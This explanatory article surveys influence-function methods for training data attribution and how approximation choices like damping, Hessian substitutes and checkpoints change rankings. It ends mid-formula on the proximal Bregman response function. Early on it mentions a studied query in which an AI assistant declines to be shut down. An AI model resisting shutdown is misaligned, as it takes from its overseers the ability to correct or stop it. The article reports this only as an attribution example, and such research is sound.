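# How influence estimates change with approximation choices, and whether published rankings can be reproduced

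## What an influence estimate is and what must be chosen to compute one

Training data attribution traces a model's outputs back to the training examples that shaped them. The model is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts each example. For a large language model, the examples are documents, and the loss on a document is high when the model gives low probability to the words that come next. An attribution method takes one output of the trained model, called the query, and scores each training document for its part in producing that output. Sorting the documents by score gives a ranking, and researchers usually publish the top of it.

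*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), a project at the AI company Anthropic, produced some of the best-known rankings, for models of up to 52 billion weights. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For the largest model, the top-ranked passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one concerned Anglican bishops in colonial America. The scores behind such rankings estimate a causal effect, but which effect they estimate, and how well, depends on choices that the rankings don't show, so the top passages may not be the ones that made the model give its reply.

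### Taking one document out

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the outputs. The change in output is the document's leave-one-out effect. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so even two runs on identical data produce different models. As *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes, fixing the starting weights and the order makes the output depend only on the data.

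Measuring this effect for every document in a large corpus is impractical. The web corpus searched in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) holds 365 million passages, and leaving each one out in turn would take 365 million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into machine learning. Each example has a weight of 1 in the training loss, and removing the example means setting its weight to 0. The influence function is the rate at which the output changes when one of these weights moves slightly away from 1, and it can be computed with calculus, without retraining.

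The derivation is short. Let $J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ be the average training loss over $N$ documents, and let $\theta^\star$ be the weights that minimise it. Add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to one document $z$ and call the new minimiser $\theta(\epsilon)$. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes in every direction, is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

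Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^\star) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Now let $m(\theta)$ be the loss on the query. By the chain rule $m$ changes at the rate $-\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Removing the document corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$, so the predicted rise in the query loss after removal is $1/N$ times the score

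$$s(z) = \nabla m(\theta^\star)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^\star),$$

that is, the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. A positive score means that the model would do worse on the query without the document. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every document and has no effect on the ranking. (Papers differ on the sign, which matters when comparing published numbers.)

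The training gradient shows which way the document pushes the weights, and the query gradient shows which changes to the weights would change the output. The inverse Hessian, which comes between them in the formula, enlarges movement in directions of low curvature. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points. Where the rest of the data barely constrains the weights, one document can shift them a long way. To check that the term matters, they trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label appeared to help and every image with the other label appeared to harm, although many same-label images in fact did harm.

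They also compared the formula with real retraining. Using a logistic regression classifier on all ten digits, they removed each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image, one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. Logistic regression is a favorable case for the formula because its loss has a single lowest point and training reaches it.

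### Why the Hessian needs a substitute

A language model's Hessian is hard to invert because it is so large. A model with 52 billion weights has a Hessian with about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

The other obstacle is flat or negative curvature in the loss, which a faster computer would not fix. Along a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the score contains the product of the two gradients' components divided by $h$. This term grows without bound as $h$ approaches zero and has the wrong sign where $h$ is negative. Large networks can have both kinds of direction. They often have more weights than the data can determine, which leaves some directions flat, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so some directions still curve downwards. Researchers have several ways to handle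 this, and most pipelines combine two or three of them.

**Damping** adds a constant $\lambda$ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal. This raises every curvature by $\lambda$ and, if $\lambda$ is large enough, makes the matrix invertible. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to penalising the squared distance from the trained weights. They argued that damped estimates in neural networks track the proximal Bregman response function rather than the leave-one-out effect. This function measures the effect of adjusting a trained model for one example while keeping it close to its present weights and predictions.

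**The Gauss-Newton Hessian** keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and treats the network as linear near its trained weights. Its curvature is never negative but can be zero, so it also needs damping. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) splits the full Hessian into the Gauss-Newton part and a remainder, which vanishes, for example, when the network predicts every training example almost perfectly.

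*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced **K-FAC** to speed up training. K-FAC ignores curvature between different layers and approximates each layer's block by combining two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. K-FAC assumes that inputs and gradients are statistically independent, and Hong and colleagues point out that this discards any link between the two on individual examples.

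**EK-FAC**, or eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the average squared gradient. It can't correct the directions themselves if they are wrong. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced the method. Grosse and colleagues chose EK-FAC for their language models, where its estimates were about as close to the proximal Bregman response function as those of much slower solvers.

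The slower solvers, conjugate gradient and LiSSA, approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without forming the Hessian explicitly. They repeatedly multiply vectors by the Hessian, often over thousands of steps.

**Gradient similarity** ignores curvature by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the query gradient and the training gradient. In the *dattri* software library (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), this is "Grad-Dot". "Grad-Cos" also divides by the lengths of the gradients, and TracIn adds up dot products from several points in training. As the damping term $\lambda$ becomes much larger than the curvatures, every direction is divided by nearly the same number, and the damped ranking approaches the gradient-similarity ranking.

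**Gradient projection** multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it from billions of numbers to a few thousand. Researchers can then store one short vector per document and reuse it for every later query. The TRAK method (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) depends on projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that projection can add significant error, and that using too few dimensions may prevent TRAK from reliably identifying influential examples.

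### The list of choices

Computing an influence score requires at least eight choices. The table lists those made by two teams that ranked pretraining text for language models with billions of weights.

| Choice | Grosse and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measured behaviour | Log-probability of the completion, given the prompt | Loss on the completion |
| Checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) | Final pretrained weights | Trained model |
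| Hessian approximation | EK-FAC | Running averages of squared gradients from the training optimiser, then a Gauss-Newton substitute estimated on projected gradients |
| Damping | 0.1 times the mean curvature, set layer by layer | No such term in the formula; a mixing weight of 0.90 or 0.99 for curvature taken from the queries |
| Layers | Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers only | All except the token embedding |
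| Projection | None for documents; query gradients compressed | Random, to 65,536 dimensions |
| Normalisation | None | Every gradient scaled to length 1 |
| Candidate set (documents actually scored) | At least 10 million sampled sequences in most experiments | All 365 million passages, or 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences |

The measured behaviour is the row where the two teams agree, since log-probability is the loss with its sign reversed. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the log-odds of the correct answer, and Park and colleagues let the function be chosen to suit the setting under study. In the dattri library, the user supplies the measured function, the checkpoint and the damping.

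Wang and colleagues call the checkpoint an implicit setting that the literature has largely overlooked. In theory, the gradients should be computed at the minimum of the loss, but in practice a user can compute them from any saved copy of the weights.

The choice of layers can hide documents. Language models alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with MLP layers, which process each word separately. Grosse and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed and acknowledged that this probably misses some patterns of influence. After scoring, they also left out of their displayed results, unless they said otherwise, any sequence whose influence was concentrated in a few words, because such sequences often looked irrelevant. They did not know whether this concentrated influence was real or an algorithmic error.

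Some documents have very large gradients and rank near the top for many queries, whatever the queries are about. Normalisation prevents this by scaling all gradients to the same length, but the score then no longer estimates the document's whole effect.

The choice of candidate set affects the results as well as the amount of computation. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues at first kept only the 10,000 sequences with the best word overlap for each query. They warned that this biases the results significantly, since it hides cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common. Chang and colleagues tested their own version of TRAK on finding the sentence that states a fact. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per query, but 0.001 against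 all 19.6 million sentences. The small candidate set had hidden this failure, which they attributed mostly to two of the other choices, TRAK's output function and its lack of normalisation.

Changing the measured behaviour changes the target quantity, the exact number that the estimate is meant to approximate. Using K-FAC in place of the Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps the same target but changes how close the estimate comes to it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, use "approximation error" for the distance between an estimate and its own target, and "specification mismatch" for disagreement between methods with different targets. Damping is hard to classify because it makes the inversion possible, which sounds like approximation, but also adds a penalty that was not in the original problem.

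### Measuring agreement

Spearman correlation, one of three numbers that recur in this literature, measures how closely two orderings agree. It is the ordinary correlation calculated from each score's position in its own list instead of the score itself. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If two lists rank the same four documents and differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 0.8.

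Top-k overlap is the share of the first $k$ documents in one list that also appear among the first $k$ in the other. It can be zero even when the Spearman correlation is almost 1. For example, if the top hundred of a million documents swap places with the next hundred, and each block keeps its internal order, the top-100 overlap drops from 1 to 0 while the Spearman correlation falls by about one part in a hundred billion. Readers of published rankings mostly care about the top of the list, and a high correlation over the whole corpus is weak evidence that the top documents match.

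Both of these compare one set of scores with another. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined, compares scores with retrained models. The evaluator draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, trains a model on each, and records the actual output $f$ on the query, signed so that a helpful document raises it. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the scores $s_i$ of the documents in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two:

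$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

averaged over queries. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough, which is affordable for a small image classifier and out of the question for a frontier language model. The definition also assumes that the effects of documents add up, so that two near-duplicates count twice even if the second taught the model nothing new. And because each prediction sums over a large part of the dataset, a method can earn a good LDS and still be wrong about which ten documents belong at the top.

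### Two documents and one constant

A model with two weights is enough to show how a single choice reorders a ranking. Let the Hessian be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.01, so that the training data holds the first weight firmly in place and barely constrains the second. The query gradient is $(1, 1)$: the output is equally sensitive to both weights. Document A has gradient $(1, 0)$ and pushes hard on the first weight. Document B has gradient $(0, 0.1)$ and pushes gently on the second. With damping $d$ the scores are

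$$s_A = \frac{1}{1+d}, \qquad s_B = \frac{0.1}{0.01+d}.$$

| Damping $d$ | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.09 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | Tie |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.099 | A |

With little damping, B's estimated influence is nine times A's, because B's small gradient lies in a direction where the loss has almost no curvature. Heavier damping makes this difference in curvature matter less, so A's larger gradient gives it the larger influence. At very high damping, A's influence approaches ten times B's, the same ratio that gradient similarity gives.

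Even if a rule sets the damping, the ranking can still depend on the rule's multiplier. The rule that Grosse and colleagues used, 0.1 times the mean curvature, would here give $d = 0.0505$ and put B ahead by 1.65 to 0.95. With a multiplier of 0.2, $d$ would be 0.101, just above the value at which A and B tie, and A would lead very slightly.

The other choices can determine the ranking regardless of the level of damping. If the user divides each document's score by the length of its gradient, B ranks first. If the user leaves out the layer that contains the second weight, B scores zero and A ranks first.

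Real models show the same sensitivity to damping. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tested, raising damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. Some methods are less sensitive. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports that, on small image classifiers, results for two of four variants barely changed as damping rose from 0.005 to 0.1, and the other two were somewhat less stable.

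If the loss in the example were exactly quadratic and training had reached its minimum, the undamped scores, 1 for A and 10 for B, would give the true effect of a slight reweighting, and any damping would add error. Neural networks meet neither condition, and without damping the formula often gives no usable value. Different values of $d$ can therefore rank the same two documents differently for the same model, and correct arithmetic alone does not show which ranking, if any, is right.

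## The case that rankings disagree because the approximations are poor

Retraining the model without A, and then without B, would settle the two-document example without requiring a damping constant. On this view, the effect of a training example is a fact about the training procedure, some estimates come closer to it than others, and published rankings disagree because most of the estimates are still inaccurate.

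The view comes with a prediction, that rankings will converge as the algorithms improve, and the arithmetic of correlations makes it fairly precise. Suppose two methods have LDS values of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ for the same query and the same retrained models. The rank correlation between the two methods' own predictions for those models must then be at least

$$\rho_1\rho_2-\sqrt{(1-\rho_1^2)(1-\rho_2^2)}.$$

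Two methods that both score 0.95 must agree with each other at 0.80 or more. Two methods that both score 0.5 can correlate at anything from −0.5 to 1. Disagreement between mediocre methods is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things, or that there is nothing to measure. (Like LDS itself, the bound covers random subsets of the data and not the top of a ranking.)

### Where the formula works

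Koh and Liang's logistic regression on handwritten digits, with 7,840 weights and 55,000 images, met the formula's conditions because its loss was smooth and strictly convex (curving upwards in every direction) and training reached the lowest point. The influence estimates still matched real retraining when they computed the inverse with a stochastic solver that took less computation. The solver used one random training image per step for 5,000 steps, and they averaged ten such passes. A single pass gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images.

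Koh and Liang then relaxed the conditions by testing a support vector machine, another simple classifier, whose loss has a kink in it. The second derivative does not exist at the kink and is zero everywhere else, so the Hessian does not reflect how close a training image is to the kink, and the estimates greatly overshot the real effects. They then kept the same trained weights and used a slightly rounded version of the loss for the influence calculation only, and the correlation with real retraining was 0.95. The model and the data were the same in both calculations, so the error had come from the approximation.

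Koh and Liang's hardest test was a small convolutional network, a type of image model, with 2,616 weights. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had negative curvature. With damping of 0.01, the estimates for the 100 most influential images still correlated at 0.86 with the actual changes. They measured those changes by removing an image and continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch, a shortcut that was later disputed.

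### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this success carried over to other networks and found that it mostly did not. They first used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to invert the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51, and they had to add damping of 0.001 to make the Hessian invertible. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Because the inverse was exact, errors in approximating it can't explain these results. Switching to the stochastic solver lowered the correlations only slightly, though by more in deeper networks.

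Basu and colleagues attributed the poor estimates to the Taylor expansion behind the formula. The influence function predicts the new weights by extending a straight line from the old ones, and the prediction fails if the true path bends. They compared the predicted changes in the weights with the actual changes and found a large gap in networks without weight decay and in networks more than five layers deep. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, also rose with depth, and they suggested that high curvature produces the Taylor error. But the two are only loosely linked, because if the loss were exactly quadratic, the formula would give the right rate of change however steep the curvature. The error comes from curvature that changes as the weights move, which the largest eigenvalue doesn't measure.

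They then tested standard image networks. For each one, they took the test image with the highest loss, removed the 40 top-ranked training images one at a time, and continued training for 6% of the original steps. The table gives their Spearman correlations on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), with the networks listed roughly from smallest to deepest.

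| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Each correlation comes from one test image and forty training images. Two unrelated lists of forty values would often have a correlation of 0.16 or −0.16 by chance, so small gaps mean little. The decline with depth on MNIST is clear, though. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. The correlation also varied widely with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for a small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST.

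On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. In this case they doubted the check itself. When they trained the model for two more epochs (passes through the data) with nothing removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

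Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the checking procedure may have caused the fragility. They reran the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starting weights and found that neither depth nor width had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. They attributed the conflict with the 2020 results partly to the earlier work's lack of statistical tests.

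Epifano and colleagues did not exactly replicate the earlier Iris work. They retrained only the top layer of each network, computed influence for that layer alone, and removed the 40 training examples with the highest loss, whereas the earlier Iris results concerned the most influential sixth of the data. The larger number of repeats may therefore not be the only reason for the different result. The paper is also inconsistent about curvature. Its text reports that the largest eigenvalue rose significantly with network size, but a chart caption reports no difference.

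Epifano and colleagues had two further objections to the check. First, Spearman correlation can be high even when the estimates are poor. They show a small Iris network whose estimates follow the true effects and an MNIST network whose estimates deviate badly, and both score about 0.85. Second, continuing from the trained weights assumes that the model stays near the same minimum of the loss. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggested that the MNIST model had left its original minimum and that the measured "actual" effect came partly from that move. Basu and colleagues had defended the shortcut by showing that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations, but Epifano and colleagues replied that nobody had shown this for large datasets.

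The two teams found much the same thing with larger networks. Over ten repeats, Epifano and colleagues got a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and the correlations fell sharply as the number of weights grew. They said they could not tell exactly where or why the checks break down. If the checks were at fault, the low correlations from this period don't measure approximation error, and showing that better algorithms help required a better measure. Most later work uses LDS, often removing half the data at once and averaging each retrained output over several random seeds.

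### Fixing the inverse with ASTRA

EK-FAC gives one estimate per model, and more computation doesn't improve it. Estimates from iterative solvers improve with more steps, but slowly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in an algorithm called ASTRA.

The solver is looking for the vector $x=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}q$, where $q$ is the query gradient, $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and $\lambda$ is the damping. It repeats the update

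$$x \leftarrow x-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)x-q\big]$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. The bracket is zero only when $x$ is the right answer. Along a direction with curvature $h$, starting from zero and with no damping, $J$ steps cover the fraction $1-(1-\alpha h)^J$ of the distance, so steep directions finish almost at once and flat ones crawl.

In the two-document model, documents A and B have curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and true scores of 1 and 10. With $\alpha=0.9$, A's score is correct to within 1% after two steps. B's score is only 0.95 after 11 steps and 1.03 after 12, so stopping at 11 steps or fewer ranks A first. B needs about 500 steps to reach 9.9. Wang and colleagues derived the general rule that stopping after $J$ steps acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$, so stopping early shifts the ranking in the same way as a larger damping constant.

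ASTRA multiplies the bracket by the inverse that EK-FAC supplies:

$$x \leftarrow x-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x-q\big],$$

where $P$ is EK-FAC's version of the curvature and $\tilde\lambda$ its damping. Starting from zero with $\alpha=1$ and equal damping, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Every later step measures, on a fresh batch of training data, how badly the current answer fails the real equation, and corrects it. $P$ rescales the directions to roughly equal steepness, so flat directions no longer lag so far behind. Errors in $P$ slow the calculation down but do not change where it ends up, because the bracket still has to reach zero.

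ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. A step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings where Wang and colleagues plotted its progress, while the plain solver's best step size varied from 0.01 to 1 and its LDS was very sensitive to the choice. The few hundred extra steps per query take little compute compared with the pass over every training gradient that searching the whole dataset already requires.

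ASTRA's influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores over several separately trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain over EK-FAC was for ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where averaged scores reached an LDS of 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, so a better inverse Hessian should help most there. ASTRA beat EK-FAC at the same damping in almost every setting, which is consistent with the claim in the title of Hong and colleagues' comparison, *Better Hessians Matter*.

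Wang and colleagues also tested which directions the gains come from. On MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, they computed influence using only the directions with curvature above a threshold, then lowered the threshold from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$. Keeping only steep directions gave a worse LDS, and the score kept rising as the solver made progress in the flat ones. Heavy damping, some projections and early stopping all suppress the flat directions. Poor approximations can therefore make rankings disagree, because pipelines that suppress those directions by different amounts will rank the same documents differently.

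Still, an LDS of 0.6 is far from 1. By the bound above, two methods with that score could have a correlation of −0.28 with each other. The earlier results with exact Hessians on Iris also pointed to errors that a better inverse cannot remove. One possible source of these errors is the assumption that training reached a minimum.

### Approximating the whole run with SOURCE

Besides stopping early, developers change the learning rate during training and often train in several stages on different data. Unrolled differentiation follows the actual training steps instead of assuming that training reached a minimum. A document in the training batch at step $k$ pushes the weights by the learning rate $\eta_k$ times its gradient, divided by the batch size. Each later step $j$ multiplies this push by $I-\eta_j H_j$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian for that batch, so the push shrinks in steep directions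 and persists in flat ones. The document's effect on the final weights is the sum of what remains of its pushes at the end of training. Storage limits this method, because the calculation needs the weights from every step. The largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling by 2024 had about 300,000 weights.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced SOURCE, which works from a handful of checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the learning rate $\eta$, the average Hessian $H$ and the document's average gradient $g$ as constant within each segment. For a segment of $K$ steps, the sum of pushes then has a closed form:

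$$r=\tfrac{1}{N}\big(I-e^{-\eta K H}\big)H^{-1}g.$$

Multiplying $r$ by $e^{-\eta K H}$ for each later segment, using that segment's $\eta$, $K$ and $H$, accounts for the shrinkage during those segments. In practice, the user saves six checkpoints, groups them into early, middle and late segments, estimates the curvature at each checkpoint with EK-FAC, and adds the results for the three segments.

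The formula also explains damping. In steep directions the factor in front of $g$ behaves like the inverse Hessian, and in flat directions it levels off at $\eta K$. This is close to a damped inverse with $\lambda=1/(\eta K)$, so ordinary damped influence functions are roughly SOURCE with one segment. Users normally tune $\lambda$ by hand, but it can be set from the learning rate and the number of steps.

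In the two-document model, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one segment, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.95 after 100 steps of training. After 200 steps, B leads with a score of 1.81. The order depends on how long the developer trained, and both orders are correct, because the shorter run had not yet moved far along the flat direction in which B pushes the parameters. This helps the poor-approximation view, because some damping values that seem arbitrary can be treated as approximations to a quantity that can be calculated from the training log.

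Bae, Lin and colleagues tested models ranging from 560,000 weights to a 120-million-weight version of GPT-2. With one trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions. With averaging over ten models, it led on every task except ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the network on which ASTRA later gained most. SOURCE's advantage was clearest where influence functions are least justified. For models stopped after three epochs of training on deliberately corrupted data, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. When a model had trained on one dataset and then another, SOURCE could score documents from the first stage separately, which influence functions cannot do.

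They also ran a test closer to what readers do with a ranking. For 100 test examples that the model classified correctly, they removed the top-ranked training examples, retrained, and counted how many of the 100 the new model got wrong. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples caused more errors than removing those of the other methods. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions, and a variant that averages the weights within each of three segments takes three times as much.

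One result from Bae, Lin and colleagues fits this view poorly. When they checked the methods by removing a single training example instead of a large subset, the LDS of every method, including SOURCE, dropped sharply. They take this as a sign that single removals are an unreliable check, in line with Epifano and colleagues. They may well be right, but published rankings order single documents.

### Replaying the run exactly with MAGIC

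Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, got rid of most of the approximations. They fix the starting weights and the data order, and differentiate the output on a query with respect to each document's weight in the training loss. MAGIC computes these derivatives with an algorithm called REPLAY:

1. Train the model and save a few checkpoints on the way.
2. At the end, compute the gradient of the query loss with respect to the final state, meaning the weights and any running averages the optimiser keeps.
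3. Go back one update at a time. At each update, reload the earlier state and its batch, and work out how much each document in the batch changed the output through that update. Then convert the gradient into one with respect to the earlier state.
4. Add up each document's contributions over all the updates.

Step 3 needs every intermediate state, and storing them all was the obstacle to exact unrolling. REPLAY rebuilds a missing state by rerunning the updates from the last checkpoint before it, as *GUILD* (2026) explains in applying MAGIC to imitation learning, where a policy learns from recorded demonstrations. The number of stored states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. This approach doesn't require inverting a Hessian, choosing a damping value, or training to a minimum.

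For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with a random 1% of the training images removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also accurately predicted the size of the changes, while predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude until Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them.

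These scores aren't directly comparable with ASTRA's. Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data and compared predictions with retraining under the same seed, while Wang and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over seeds. TRAK and EK-FAC usually aim to predict the average over seeds, so comparing them with one fixed run penalizes them for that run's difference from the average. MAGIC's score fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, because a derivative taken at the full dataset is less accurate further from it. Even so, 0.97 is strong evidence that removing data has a definite effect in a fixed run and that earlier methods missed most of it.

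MAGIC needs as much compute as three to five training runs for each query. On CIFAR-10 this took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs hardly grows. Nobody is likely to use the compute of several pretraining runs to explain one answer from a frontier model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce the compute per query by recovering the derivatives for many queries together.

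The other requirement is that training be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no method that adds up per-document scores can predict the output of such routines well. They work around this by training for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, which leaves the documents from those steps without scores.

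MAGIC calculates exactly how the model from one particular training run would have turned out with different data. Ilyas and Engstrom chose this target because no function of the data can predict the part of a model's behaviour that comes from training noise. But a second run of the same recipe on the same corpus has its own exact influences. If these rank the documents differently, both rankings are correct, and a better algorithm would not make them agree. Averaging over seeds would give the effect for the recipe as a whole, but it would take the compute of three to five training runs per query for each seed.

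## The case that different methods answer different questions

Two training runs on the same corpus can have different exact rankings, because each run has its own influences. Two methods applied to a single run may also have different exact rankings, because they may estimate different quantities. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the estimates that did poorly in Basu and colleagues' tests were mostly accurate, but for a quantity other than the leave-one-out effect. If so, two methods can rank the same documents differently without either being wrong, and better solvers won't make the rankings agree.

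### Five steps between retraining and the formula

Bae and colleagues compared six procedures in sequence, from leave-one-out retraining to the influence estimate, to find where estimates and retraining diverge. Each procedure makes one change to the previous one, so the difference between consecutive results shows how much that change matters. They trained a network on all the data to get weights $\theta^s$, then ran the whole sequence for each of 20 randomly chosen training examples.

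1. Retrain without the example from the original random weights (a cold start).
2. Start from $\theta^s$ instead (a warm start). The resulting difference is the **warm-start gap**. A strictly convex loss has one minimum, so both starts end at the same weights. A network with more weights than training examples usually has many minima, and the one it reaches depends on where it began.
3. Add a penalty on the squared distance from $\theta^s$. This is damping, and it produces the **proximity gap**.
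4. Replace the training loss with a similar one that $\theta^s$ already minimises. If the developer stopped training early, a warm start also continues the training, and much of the change in the weights has nothing to do with the missing example. The **non-convergence gap** measures this.
5. Replace the network's outputs with straight-line approximations and the loss with a quadratic. This adds **linearisation error**.
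6. Solve the resulting equations approximately, with LiSSA. This adds **solver error**.

Bae and colleagues call three of these differences "gaps" because they lie between correct solutions to different problems. Only linearisation and the solver introduce errors in the ordinary sense. The table gives the size of each difference, measured as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data.

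| Source of difference | Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | ResNet-20, MNIST | Two-layer language model, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, all five were 0.000. The errors made up less than 1% of the total in the two image networks and about 5% in the language model. That is still small, but this was the only language model tested, and it had just two layers.

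Heavier damping lowered the solver and linearisation errors but raised the proximity gap. Linearisation error was lower in wider networks and rose sharply with the share of data removed. Depth had no strong effect, which agrees with Epifano and colleagues but not with Basu and colleagues.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The fourth procedure defines the proximal Bregman response function. When the weight of an example $z$ falls by $\epsilon$, the function gives the new model weights

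$$r(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the network's output on training example $i$, $\lambda$ is the damping, and $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence

$$D_i(y,y^s)=L(y,t_i)-L(y^s,t_i)-\nabla L(y^s,t_i)^\top(y-y^s),$$

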